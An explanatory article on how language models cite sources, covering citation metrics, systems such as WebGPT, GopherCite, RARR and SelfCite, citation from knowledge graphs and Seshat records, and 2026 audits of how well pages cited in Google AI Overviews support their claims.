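| The Statute of Laborers barred employers from paying more than before the plague. | B, D | 1 | B: 1, D: 0 |
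| English real wages rose from the 1350s until about 1450. | C, E | 1 | C: 1, E: 1 |
| They rose because the plague had made labor scarce. | none | 0 | none |

In the second sentence, D is unnecessary because it contains nothing about the statute and B supports the sentence without it. The third sentence needs both of its citations, since C lacks the end of the rise and E lacks the beginning. Both count as precise because removing either one would leave the sentence unsupported. The fourth sentence has no citation and gets 0.

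citation recall = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75

citation precision = (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.80

Later work often combines the two in their harmonic mean, citation F1, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does:

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 ÷ (0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 0.77

Passage C has nothing about the cause of the rise, so attaching it to the fourth sentence would leave recall at 0.75 and lower precision to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, even though the answer would look better sourced. Deleting the sentence would raise recall to 1. A historian would most want to see support for the causal claim, but it counts the same as the other three in the formula.

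The definition of precision also unfairly penalizes some passages that support only part of a sentence. If D had confirmed part of the second sentence, such as the existence of the statute, it would still have counted as irrelevant, because the checker detects only full support. A second passage that supports the whole sentence is not penalized. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the definition.

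A poor answer can easily score high. Gao, Yen and colleagues had a program copy the top passage and cite it. This earned 99.4 percent on both measures, although the result read badly and contained fewer of the expected answers than ChatGPT's. The scores also depend on the checker, which matched human judgments of citation recall 85 percent of the time. In *CITECHECK*, a Chinese test by Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), even GPT-4o missed more than a quarter of the unsupported statements. Both measures are still in use, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that include more than text.

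### Citing before, during or after writing

Systems differ in when the model picks its evidence. WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built from GPT-3, collected it before writing the answer. The model browsed the web in a text-only browser, using commands such as "Search" and "Quote". When it quoted an extract, the software checked that the words occurred on the current page, then stored them with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model received the question and its extracts and wrote an answer that cited them. The check guaranteed that each extract had been on the page, but the answer could still include claims that the extracts didn't support.

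GopherCite, built at DeepMind by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) and described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, reversed the order. With the retrieved documents *c* in the prompt, the model wrote its answer first and the quotation second:

P(answer, quotation | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(quotation | answer, question, *c*)

The software prevented misquotation by allowing only continuations that matched the document word for word while the model was writing a quotation. Human raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set of how and why questions. Menick and colleagues state that their method is not designed to ensure that the quotation is the reason for the answer. As the second factor in the formula shows, the model looks for a quotation to suit an answer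 it has already given. The quotation may therefore be a post-rationalization, though the documents were available from the start and may have shaped the answer too.

A system can also write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterward. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the most similar passage to each statement. On the Reddit questions, these answers covered 18.6 percent of the reference points, compared with 12.0 percent for answers written from passages, but citation recall fell from 51.1 to 15.5 percent. The model often wrote something correct that didn't closely match any passage. These figures come from a 2023 model, but the mismatch doesn't depend on the model's age, because the search has to find a source for wording that didn't come from one.

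*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that edits a finished text when it disagrees with a retrieved document. A model turns the text into questions, and the system searches the web for each one and keeps the four-sentence snippet it ranks most relevant. It then checks whether the text and the snippet give the same answer. If they don't, it corrects the text while changing as little as possible. In one example, a text states that a sleeper's nose switches nostrils every 45 minutes, but a snippet gives about two hours, so the system corrects the number. The final report lists up to five snippets.

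The searches use open questions, such as how often nostrils switch, so they are more likely to turn up evidence against the text than a search for the original sentence would be. But the system handles snippets one at a time, so if two sources disagree, as they do on wages in medieval Egypt, a later snippet can overwrite a correction based on an earlier one. A sentence can also survive because the search found nothing that contradicts it. The system chooses the snippets for its report by their relevance to the questions, so a listed snippet may not support the text. Gao, Dai and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their method because a source can be wrong.

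Picking among finished answers is a simpler repair. Gao, Yen and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one that the checker scored highest for citation recall. In a sample that people also rated, the checker's score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6, so about half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the checker overrated.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) returns to picking quotations first, but controls the writing more tightly. The model selects relevant quotations from the documents, and software discards any that don't appear there verbatim. The model then sorts the remaining quotations into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time from their groups, so each sentence is linked to the quotations behind it.

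They compared this with ALCE's method of citing whole documents, using Google's Gemini model for both. In question answering, the share of sentences that a checker judged supported rose from 49.8 to 78.7 percent, and to 89.3 percent in a version that combined planning and writing. The cited text shrank from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 65, and to 48 in the combined version. But in news summaries, support fell from 88.7 to 79.5 percent, and to 72.8 percent in the combined version. Part of the difference between the tasks probably comes from ALCE's method, which left 27 percent of its sentences uncited in question answering but only 3 percent in summaries. A whole document is also more likely than a short extract to contain the support somewhere.

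When a model chooses quotations before it writes, readers can more easily see where a sentence came from, but the model can still leave out quotations about Spain.

### Exact positions in a document

Developers no longer have to build quotation checks themselves. In January 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched a programming interface (API) that returns the location of each cited passage. A developer submits documents and a question, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude's answer comes back in segments, each of which can carry a list of citations. For plain text, a citation gives the position of the first character, counting from zero, and the position just after the last. In an example from Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, "The grass is green." and the space after it run from 0 to 20, and "The sky is blue." runs from 20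 to 36. Citations to PDFs give page numbers, and citations to blocks of text supplied by the developer give block numbers.

To quote a passage, Claude writes a short code for its location, and software copies the text from the document. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation guaranteed that citations contain valid pointers to the documents, and this method makes that guarantee credible.

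The guarantee is only that the quoted text exists in the document. If Claude wrote "English real wages doubled within two years of the plague" and cited a sentence that reads "The plague reached England in 1348," the position would be valid and the quotation exact, but the source would not support the claim. A quotation can also mislead by omitting what follows. If a historian writes "Wages rose at once. This is a myth," citing only the first sentence would present a claim the historian rejects as if the historian had made it.

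At launch, Anthropic (2025) said the feature references the sentences Claude "uses to generate responses", and the current documentation describes the cited passages as supporting each claim. Both may often be true, but a valid position guarantees neither. In an outside test, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025, *SelfCite*) ran the interface with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about long documents and had GPT-4o judge whether the citations supported the answers. The average citation F1 was 81.3, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for an older Claude model when each was only instructed to cite. Citation recall ranged from 61 to 89 percent across the five sets of questions. In this test, exact positions went along with better citations, but many statements still lacked full support.

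Some limits matter especially for historical work. Anthropic notes that a scanned PDF without extractable text can't be cited, which rules out many archival documents until someone transcribes them. Claude reads a document's title and any background notes but can't cite them, so it can't cite a date that appears only in the catalog entry. The interface also doesn't guarantee a citation for every item a developer asks Claude to extract. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a related format that lets a retrieval system pass its own passages to Claude. Each citation then carries the title and source the developer supplied, so if the catalog has a charter under the wrong year, the citation will repeat the mistake.

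### Training models to cite better

SelfCite, the method that Chuang and colleagues were testing, trains a model to choose citations by whether they affect its own output. The model writes a statement *r* from a context *C* (all the sentences in the prompt's documents) and cites some of those sentences, *E*. The software then measures how probable the model finds the same statement after two changes to the context:

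drop = log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)

reward = drop + hold = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

A large drop means the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences, and a high hold means those sentences are enough by themselves. Suppose a wage figure has a probability of 0.20 with the whole context, 0.16 with only the cited sentences and 0.02 without them. With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.30 and the hold is −0.22, which add up to a reward of 2.08.

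Chuang and colleagues' method generates ten candidate citation lists for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. They then used pairs of better and worse lists, from 2,000 documents and questions, to train the model to prefer the better ones. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. The preferred lists tended to be slightly longer, so the researchers had to correct for length. Without the correction, the model learned to cite more sentences instead of better ones, and its precision on one set of questions was 63 percent, compared with 82 percent with the correction. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

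This reward comes closer to measuring citation faithfulness than a checker that only compares texts, while training that rewards only correct answers provides no signal about faithfulness. But if the model already knows that the plague reached England in 1348, removing the source hardly changes the probability of the statement, so a good citation gets almost no reward. The same happens when another passage repeats the fact. Also, the reported improvement is in how well the citations support the statements, as judged by GPT-4o, so it doesn't directly show how often the final citations name the text that the model used.

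Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, train a model to settle the citations before any sentence exists. They start from the number of ways to get citations wrong. With *n* documents and *m* claims, each of which can cite any non-empty set of documents, there are

(2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ

possible assignments. For five documents and four claims that makes 31⁴, or 923,521. In their method, a first model draws up a map that lists each point the answer should make and the documents that support it, and leaves the map empty if the documents support nothing. A second model turns the map into sentences and copies the citations from it. This reduces the second model's options to a single assignment, but the first model still has to find the right one, and a mistake in the map carries straight through to the answer.

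With a small language model of 1.5 billion weights, the method raised the F1 score for citations from the previous best of 66.8 to 80.7 on ambiguous factual questions, and from 51.4 to 77.3 on experts' questions. The Reddit questions are about how and why, so they are the most similar to a question about why wages rose. On these, the score reached only 43.1, up from 37.7. For 793 of the 1,000 Reddit questions, the retrieved documents didn't contain enough evidence for an answer, so the right response was to decline.

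## Can a knowledge graph or historical databank serve as the cited source?

A citation can point to a database entry instead of a passage. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome). The subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and the relations are the edges between them. Triples that share a node can form a path. For example, (Orazio Gentileschi, child, Artemisia Gentileschi) followed by the triple about Rome leads from the painter Orazio to his daughter's birthplace. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, gives every node an identifier, so a citation can point to an exact entry.

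A claim about a historical pattern depends on counting cases, which software can do with entries like these but not easily with prose. First, though, a person or a model has to turn a source into an entry.

### Two case claims as triples

A claim about wages doesn't fit into one triple, because it needs a direction, a place, dates and a source. The usual solution is to make the claim a node and attach each detail with its own triple. The table shows two case claims about wages after the Black Death in a small graph made up for illustration. Its first row contains two triples, (claim 1, place, Egypt) and (claim 2, place, Spain).

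| Relation | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| place | Egypt | Spain |
| measure | real wages | real wages |
| start year | 1323 | 1348 |
| end year | 1385 | 1400 |
| direction | rose | fell |
| source | Pamuk and Shatzmiller | Jedwab and colleagues |

A query is a pattern with blanks for the database software to fill. In SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, the core of a query that counts cases for and against the pattern is:

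```
SELECT ?direction (COUNT(DISTINCT ?place) AS ?places)
WHERE {
  ?claim :measure :real_wages ;
         :direction ?direction ;
         :place ?place .
}
GROUP BY ?direction
```

The words with question marks are the blanks. The software finds every claim about real wages, groups the claims by direction and counts the different places in each group. Here it returns one place where wages rose and one where they fell. A model could cite both claims, and a reader could rerun the query.

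Pamuk and Shatzmiller's figures also show a fall in Egypt between 1323 and 1430. If someone adds that as claim 3, the count becomes one place for and two against, with Egypt on both sides. Limiting the query to claims that end between 1380 and 1410 returns the count to one each, while requiring an end year after 1420 leaves only the Egyptian fall. Anyone can read and change the line of the query that sets the end year, though the query can't determine which end year is right.

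The triples have lost some information. "The end of the fourteenth century" has become 1400, and "Spain" covers several kingdoms. No triple records that Claim 1 measures wages in wheat. Further triples could record these details, but only if the graph's designer provided relations for them.

### Answers that cite triples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Generation*, tested whether models can cite triples when they write about people from the past. Their task, KaLMA, has 1,085 sets of questions covering lives from 1950 BCE to 2001 CE. Software retrieves Wikidata triples about the people in a question, and the model cites the ones it relies on after each sentence. If a sentence needs a fact that the graph lacks, the model should mark it "not applicable". In one example, the answer cites a triple for Artemisia Gentileschi's birthplace but marks her date of birth as unsupported.

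Each question comes with a minimum set of triples needed to answer it, about seven on average. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Measure | What it checks | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The cited triple is in the retrieved graph | 97.6% |
| Alignment | The cited triple matches its sentence | 92.0% |
| Precision | The cited triple is in the minimum set | 36.0% |
| Recall | The answer cites each triple in the minimum set | 43.6% |

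Precision is low partly because the scoring counts a true and fitting triple as an error if it is outside the minimum set. The recall is more worrying, because the answers left more than half of the needed facts uncited. When Li and colleagues deleted three needed triples from each graph, recall in that test fell from 57.1 to 20.4 percent, but correctness fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent. A reader checking the citations one by one would hardly have noticed the gaps. The "not applicable" mark caught only about 15 percent of the missing facts, though newer models may do better.

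The alignment check also tests whether the sentence implies the triple, whereas support requires the triple to imply the sentence. "Plague deaths raised wages in Egypt" implies that wages there rose, but a triple recording the rise doesn't support the claim that plague caused it. Human raters who judged support gave scores within 2.5 points of the automatic ones, so the direction made little difference for biographical facts. It would probably matter more for causal claims.

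A model can also label each step of its reasoning by origin. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to mark steps as based on the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. The model predicts a chain of relations that should lead to the answer, such as "teams" and then "mascot". Software then follows that chain through the graph and returns the matching paths. On WebQSP, a set of general questions, the model's first answer was right 87.1 percent of the time with these paths and 76.6 percent without them. On CWQ, which has more complex questions, the figures were 65.6 and 56.5 percent.

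Without the labels, these scores rose slightly, to 88.1 and 68.1 percent. The labels are there for the reader, so they need to be true, and answer accuracy doesn't measure whether they are. Wu and colleagues had people check 150 of the training explanations, which a larger model had written after being given the right answer. The checkers found 86 percent sound and correct for WebQSP and 83 percent for CWQ, but an explanation can be sound even if a step is labeled with the wrong origin. Without access to a graph, the model writes paths from memory that look just like real ones. Software can at least look up each triple in the graph and reject any that aren't there.

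### Correct answers without their evidence

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, separate correct answers from supported ones. An agent here is a model that queries the graph in several rounds before it answers. Its answer is supported if the question's query, run on only the triples the agent retrieved, still returns the right result. They also measure partial evidence:

evidence coverage = needed triples the agent retrieved ÷ all needed triples

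Suppose the question is where Orazio Gentileschi's daughter was born. An agent that retrieves only the triple about Artemisia's birthplace has 50 percent coverage, even though its answer, Rome, is correct.

To reward coverage, they needed training questions with known evidence. Their method, FoG, starts from a simple question and its triple, then replaces a name with a description that requires another triple. For example, "Where was Artemisia Gentileschi born?" could become "Where was Orazio Gentileschi's daughter born?" The agent earns a reward the first time it retrieves each needed triple. When they rewarded repeat retrievals too, the share of queries that refetched a needed triple rose from 8.6 to 29.4 percent.

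They tested four agents on two sets of general questions. PoG and ToG prompt GPT-4o-mini without extra training, and KG-R1's training rewards correct answers.

| Agent | WikiWebQuestions: correct | WikiWebQuestions: coverage | GTSQA: correct | GTSQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 71.9% | 69.9% | 39.3% | 25.4% |
| ToG | 72.8% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| KG-R1 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 47.7% | 54.1% |
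| FoG | 76.9% | 78.3% | 50.5% | 58.6% |

A good accuracy score is very weak evidence that the answers came from the graph. On GTSQA, at least 9 percent of PoG's correct answers never appeared in anything it retrieved. On WikiWebQuestions, GPT-4o-mini got 68.1 percent of the questions right without a graph, less than five points below ToG, which uses one.

On GTSQA, the reward for evidence raised coverage by 7.2 points and accuracy by 3.6 points, but FoG still missed about two fifths of the needed triples. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an agent used what it retrieved.

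Searches miss some evidence because the question and the graph use different words. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which airport to fly into for Rome. A model may plan a search for a relation called "fly into", but the graph lists Rome's "nearby airports". Similarly, a search for "wages" could miss claims filed under "pay".

### Query results and community summaries

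The database can also produce the answer itself. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, have a model build a graph from text and translate each question into SPARQL, and the query's result is the answer. The software also records which triples produced it. If a query asked the small wage graph where wages rose, Egypt would come back with the record

*t*₁ × *t*₂ × *t*₃

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are claim 1's triples for place, measure and direction, and multiplication means that the query needed them together. A second source for the same rise would add an alternative, + *t*₄ × *t*₅ × *t*₆. A reader could then see that the answer would survive if the first source turned out to be wrong.

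For 311 of 400 general questions, the answer could be traced all the way to exact words in a source. The conditions were favorable, because the model had access to the expected answers while it built the graphs and queries. A complete trace could still rest on a misreading. When asked for the home country of a film's director, the model correctly answered India, but the cited text called the film Indian, not the director. Another question returned nothing because the graph had two nodes for the same man. In a count of regions, duplicate nodes could turn Egypt and the Mamluk Sultanate into two cases.

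GraphRAG, a system from Microsoft, uses a graph to summarize whole collections of documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (*From Local to Global*, 2024) designed it for questions about trends and themes, which ordinary passage retrieval handles badly because it supplies only a few passages. A model reads the documents in chunks and writes short descriptions of the people, places and relationships it finds. Software merges duplicates and divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes. The model then writes a report on each community, drafts partial answers from the reports and combines the most helpful ones. In comparisons on podcasts and news, a judging model rated these answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval 72 to 79 percent of the time. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often each method made things up.

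A community report is much harder to cite than a triple. It's prose that a model wrote from model-written descriptions, and Edge and colleagues point out that an extracted relationship may not be explicit in the text. The final answer cites reports by number, listing at most five at a time, followed by "+more". The model is also encouraged to add relevant general knowledge, so the answer can include claims recalled from training. The best-connected nodes go into a report first when space is short, so thinly documented regions are the most likely to be left out. Merging descriptions may also hide a dispute like the one about Egyptian wages. The reports could help a historian find cases, but the historian would still need to cite the underlying sources.

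### Where each edge came from

A knowledge graph can contain a triple without a supporting text. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) reports that a search of Wikipedia found no sentences expressing many of the triples in a standard dataset. The search may have missed some sentences, but a historian can't check a triple that comes without a source.

Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, require a quotation for every edge. Their graph records which hospitals use which software, so its scores don't carry over to history, though the design could. Each edge has six parts:

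(subject, relation, object, quotation, web address, time of retrieval)

Software checks that the quotation appears on the page as one continuous stretch. Five separate calls to a model then vote on whether the quotation supports the edge.

Of the edges kept, 94 percent were correct, and 71 percent of the correct candidates were kept. These figures rely on an answer key that one model drafted and another rechecked, reversing 14 percent of the verdicts. A person read only part of the key, so its error rate is unknown. The 71 percent also excludes any relation that the extracting model never proposed. If more cases are missing from one region than another, the historical pattern can be distorted even if every remaining quotation is sound.

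Many quotations name only one side of a relation, as when a hospital's testimonial says "we" and the product's name is in the page title. Duran and colleagues added a step that reads the whole page to find the missing name. In a smaller test, this step raised the share of correct relations kept from 36 to 81 percent. A medieval account that lists wages under a heading with the town's name would need a similar step. The researchers also found one sentence about a hospital group repeated on 179 pages. Historians face the same problem when many textbooks repeat a wage figure from a single article, because the copies together are only one piece of evidence.

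*Cite What You Explore* (2026) describes a medical graph in which each edge lists its sources and their dates. Part of an edge's support score is based on its similarity to research abstracts. Using that kind of similarity to support wage claims would be as risky as relying on vector search.

Consistency checks can also keep a graph from recording disagreements between sources. The system in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) assigns more confidence to a new edge when independent sources agree on it and when a model judges that its source implies it, but it rejects any edge that conflicts with a fact already in the graph. If a graph allowed only one direction of wage change for Egypt, it would keep whichever account was added first and reject the other. A historical graph should keep both and attach each to its source.

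In *Reasoning with RAGged events*, Chatzikyriakidis (2025) had models build graphs from the first nine chapters of Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. For each event, the models recorded details such as its type, agent, date, coordinates and result. From the text alone, GPT-4o extracted 36 events, Claude 39 and the small model Llama 3.2 only 10. With added material from Wikidata and other sources, GPT-4o extracted 20 to 30, Claude 10 to 20 and Llama between 0 and 38. Chatzikyriakidis rated precision in words such as "excellent" and "fair" and reported no score against an answer key, so the counts don't show which graph is most accurate.

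Some errors are obvious, such as a record that names Thucydides, the war's historian, as the agent of its outbreak. Another record gives the battle of Sybota the coordinates of Ambracia, a city that took part in it. The models were instructed to infer coordinates, which Thucydides doesn't provide, so even the correct ones came from recall or an outside database, yet they appear in the same record as facts from the text. A quotation rule would have left the coordinates without support, but the sentence in which Thucydides introduces himself might still have been accepted as evidence that he was an agent. Chatzikyriakidis also translated the events into Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. A proof can confirm that a conclusion follows from the records, but not that the records are true.

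### What a Seshat record adds

People code the entries in Seshat, the databank behind the HiST-LLM test. Each record covers one variable, such as population or the presence of writing, for one polity, a political unit with start and end dates. The value may be a number, a range or a category such as "inferred absent". Coders can enter competing values where specialists disagree, or "unknown" where evidence is lacking. The record also includes an explanation and references. Research assistants draft many records and specialists review them, though some have had more scrutiny than others.

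An invented record in this style could hold most of what the wage triples left out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Polity | Mamluk Sultanate, 1250–1517 |
| Variable | Change in unskilled workers' real wages, 1323 to 1430 |
| Coded value | Fell |
| Uncertainty | About 10 percent in a basket of goods, 20 percent in wheat; Borsch finds a sharp fall |
| Explanation | Based on about a dozen wage observations for two centuries |
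| References | Pamuk and Shatzmiller; Borsch |
| Expert review | Reviewer's name, date and any changes |

A model that cited this record would give the reader the value and the reasons to doubt it. The value "unknown" is also useful, because it lets Iraq appear in the list without counting for either side. The dispute over a Seshat study of moralizing gods centered on the confusion of missing evidence with absence.

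Patterns that researchers find in the databank are often several steps removed from single records. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) used Seshat to follow 25 regions between 3800 BCE and 1800 CE. They combined coded variables into two scores, one for a society's size and one for its capacity to process information, and fitted an equation to how the scores changed. Societies tended to move toward higher scores on both, with more variation among the smaller ones. To check that pattern, a reader would have to trace the equation back to the scores, then to the coded values and finally to the references. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual jump in a region's scores may reflect limits in the data, so what looks like an upheaval could be a result of the coding.

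For a pattern claim, the benefit of using coded records usually outweighs the loss of detail, because critics can challenge the records one at a time. Someone who thinks Egypt's end year should be 1385 can change it and rerun the count, which is hard to do with a paragraph about wages. However, codes can mislead when they circulate without their explanations. "Fell" is a fair code for Spain in the late fourteenth century, but a reader who sees only the code has no reason to suspect a dispute.

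## How often do the pages cited in AI search answers support them?

Most people who ask about the past are more likely to see an answer from an AI search engine than a databank record. These engines apply retrieval-augmented generation to the whole web. The most familiar example is AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its ordinary search results. In 2026 several teams measured how often the pages cited in these summaries support them. They asked mostly about sport, health and general knowledge, and none gave a separate rate for history, so their figures are only a rough guide for claims about historical cases.

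### Checking citations by the thousand

Anyone can check a citation by reading the linked page, but auditors who check tens of thousands automate the work. Their software saves each answer with its links, downloads the linked pages and strips out the menus. A model then splits the answer into claims, and a checker compares each claim with the text of the pages. The checker is either a specialized entailment tool or a general-purpose model instructed to do the same job.

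The way an auditor splits an answer affects the score. Suppose an answer says "Plague reached Sicily in 1347 and England in 1348, and English wages rose at once," and the cited page supports both dates but not the rise in wages. An auditor who scores whole sentences would count the sentence as unsupported, while one who scores each fact separately would count two of the three facts as supported.

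Auditors often can't download or read a page. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages get into AI answers, Allaham and Diakopoulos could not use 27.1 percent of the web addresses in their audit because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or weren't text. Auditors have to decide whether an unreadable page counts against the answer.

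Faulty software can also produce a dramatic result. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no document. The researchers withdrew the figure after a reader's question led them to errors in their pipeline.

The measured error rate also depends on the checker. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, two models checked whether the real papers the agents cited supported their claims. One model marked 15.9 percent of these citations as not supporting the claim, and the other marked 10.6 percent.

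### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

To find out how reliable a checker is, auditors have people judge a sample of the same statements. The overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because a checker that is too strict and one that is too lenient can agree with people equally often. Two separate rates are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the checker passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects, with the human verdicts taken as correct in both cases. A formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses them to correct the measured rate:

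corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As an invented example, suppose a checker passes 590 of 1,000 statements, and human review of a sample gives an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 90 percent.

corrected rate = (0.59 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.49 ÷ 0.70 = 0.70

Working forward confirms this result. If 700 statements really have support, the checker passes 80 percent of them (560) and wrongly passes 10 percent of the other 300 (30), for a total of 590.

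The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates from the human sample. If the true sensitivity were 70 percent, the corrected rate would be 82 percent instead of 70. The correction also requires the checker to make mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the full set. It adjusts the overall rate but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so a historian with a list of cited cases still wouldn't know which ones to drop.

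### An audit of trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the searches that were trending in the United States each day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, and ran them through Google. About half were about sport. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an overview, with a median of eight citations each. A general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single facts and compared 98,020 of them with the readable text of every page that the same overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels:

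| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count "clear" and "vague" as support, which leaves 11.0 percent of claims unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted over about 4.1 percent of all claims and did not address another 7.0 percent.

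The label "vague" can be too generous. One claim with that label gave the time when the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end, but the page that mentioned the time was about the 2025 ceremony. A historian would be unlikely to accept a Cairo wage from 1385 as support for a claim about 1430. Without the "vague" claims, the support rate would be 84.6 percent.

The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim affects many of them. Every claim had support in 41.9 percent of overviews. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, that figure would be only about 22 percent, so the errors cluster in some overviews. In 2.7 percent of overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

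Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The checker was too generous in the other two. That is a very good result, but the sample included only 20 of the more than 80,000 "clear" claims, and the checker got one of those wrong. If that claim was actually unsupported, and the checker made the same mistake on one in 20 "clear" claims overall, the unsupported rate would rise by about four percentage points. The reviewers also worked from the pages that the checker had matched to each claim, so they may have missed relevant text elsewhere.

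Other problems make the overviews look worse than they were. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from social media or video sites, so they would count a claim as unsupported if only such a page supported it. If all the unsupported claims that this might explain were in fact supported, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. They also downloaded some pages hours or days after Google had written the overview. By then weather forecasts had changed, and the support rate for the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, was only 48.2 percent. Pages about history are much less likely to change in that time.

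### An audit of health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a far worse result. From September 16 to 18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. The questions averaged 44 words, and 96.4 percent of them produced an overview.

HallOumi, an open model built to compare AI-written text with sources, checked each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, using only the pages cited for that statement. It read each page in overlapping stretches of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if any one stretch appeared to imply it, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

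The overviews contained 24,060 statements, which fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited statements that the checker could score | 50.6% |
| Factual statements without a citation | 20.8% |
| Cited statements with an unreadable page and no support on the readable ones | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |

HallOumi passed 47.1 percent of the statements it could score. Agnoli and colleagues then judged 100 statements by hand and reached the same result on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi had rejected a statement that they accepted. It passed 51 of the 67 statements they accepted (76.1 percent sensitivity) and rejected 30 of the 33 they did not (90.9 percent specificity).

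corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 0.567

The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7 percent of the scored statements. The range around that estimate is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent, because so few statements were checked by hand.

The estimate leaves out uncited claims. Counting them as failures, much as citation recall does, would put support at about 40 percent. About 9 percent of the overviews had no citations, and the rate was 17.6 percent for questions that Agnoli and colleagues class as high risk. Long questions account for part of that. Only 5.8 percent of overviews for single-message questions of 44 words or fewer lacked citations.

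### Why the two rates are so far apart

One audit found support for 89 percent of claims and the other for an estimated 57 percent, although both examined the same Google feature in the same year. They differed in almost every other respect:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short trending searches | Longer health questions |
| What they scored | Single facts | Paragraphs and bullet points |
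| Pages they searched for support | All readable pages cited in the overview | Readable pages cited for that statement |
| No support found, but some pages unread | Counted as unsupported | Left out of the rate |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Dates | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because their questions were harder and the checkers differed. Harder questions probably account for some of it, but the effect in their own figures is small. HallOumi passed 52.2 percent of statements for the least complex questions and 46.3 percent for the most complex. For the shorter single-message questions, it passed 49.9 percent. The health topic is not an obvious cause either, because health was the best supported topic in the other audit, at 94.8 percent. However, that figure came from only 74 overviews, and people who type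 trending health searches may want much simpler information than HealthBench users do.

The unit being scored could greatly affect the result. If each fact has an 89 percent chance of being supported, a sentence with three independent facts has only about a 70 percent chance of being fully supported (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89). HallOumi also counted a sentence as supported only if one stretch of one page implied it, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail. The rule that half the sentences in a statement are enough makes it easier for a statement to count as supported. Measuring the net effect would require scoring the same overviews both ways.

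Searching every cited page also makes support easier to find. Suppose an overview cites a page about Egypt and a page about Spain, but attaches the page about Spain to its sentence about Egypt. Xu and colleagues' method would find the support on the page about Egypt and pass the claim. Agnoli and colleagues' method would reject it, as would a reader who followed the link.

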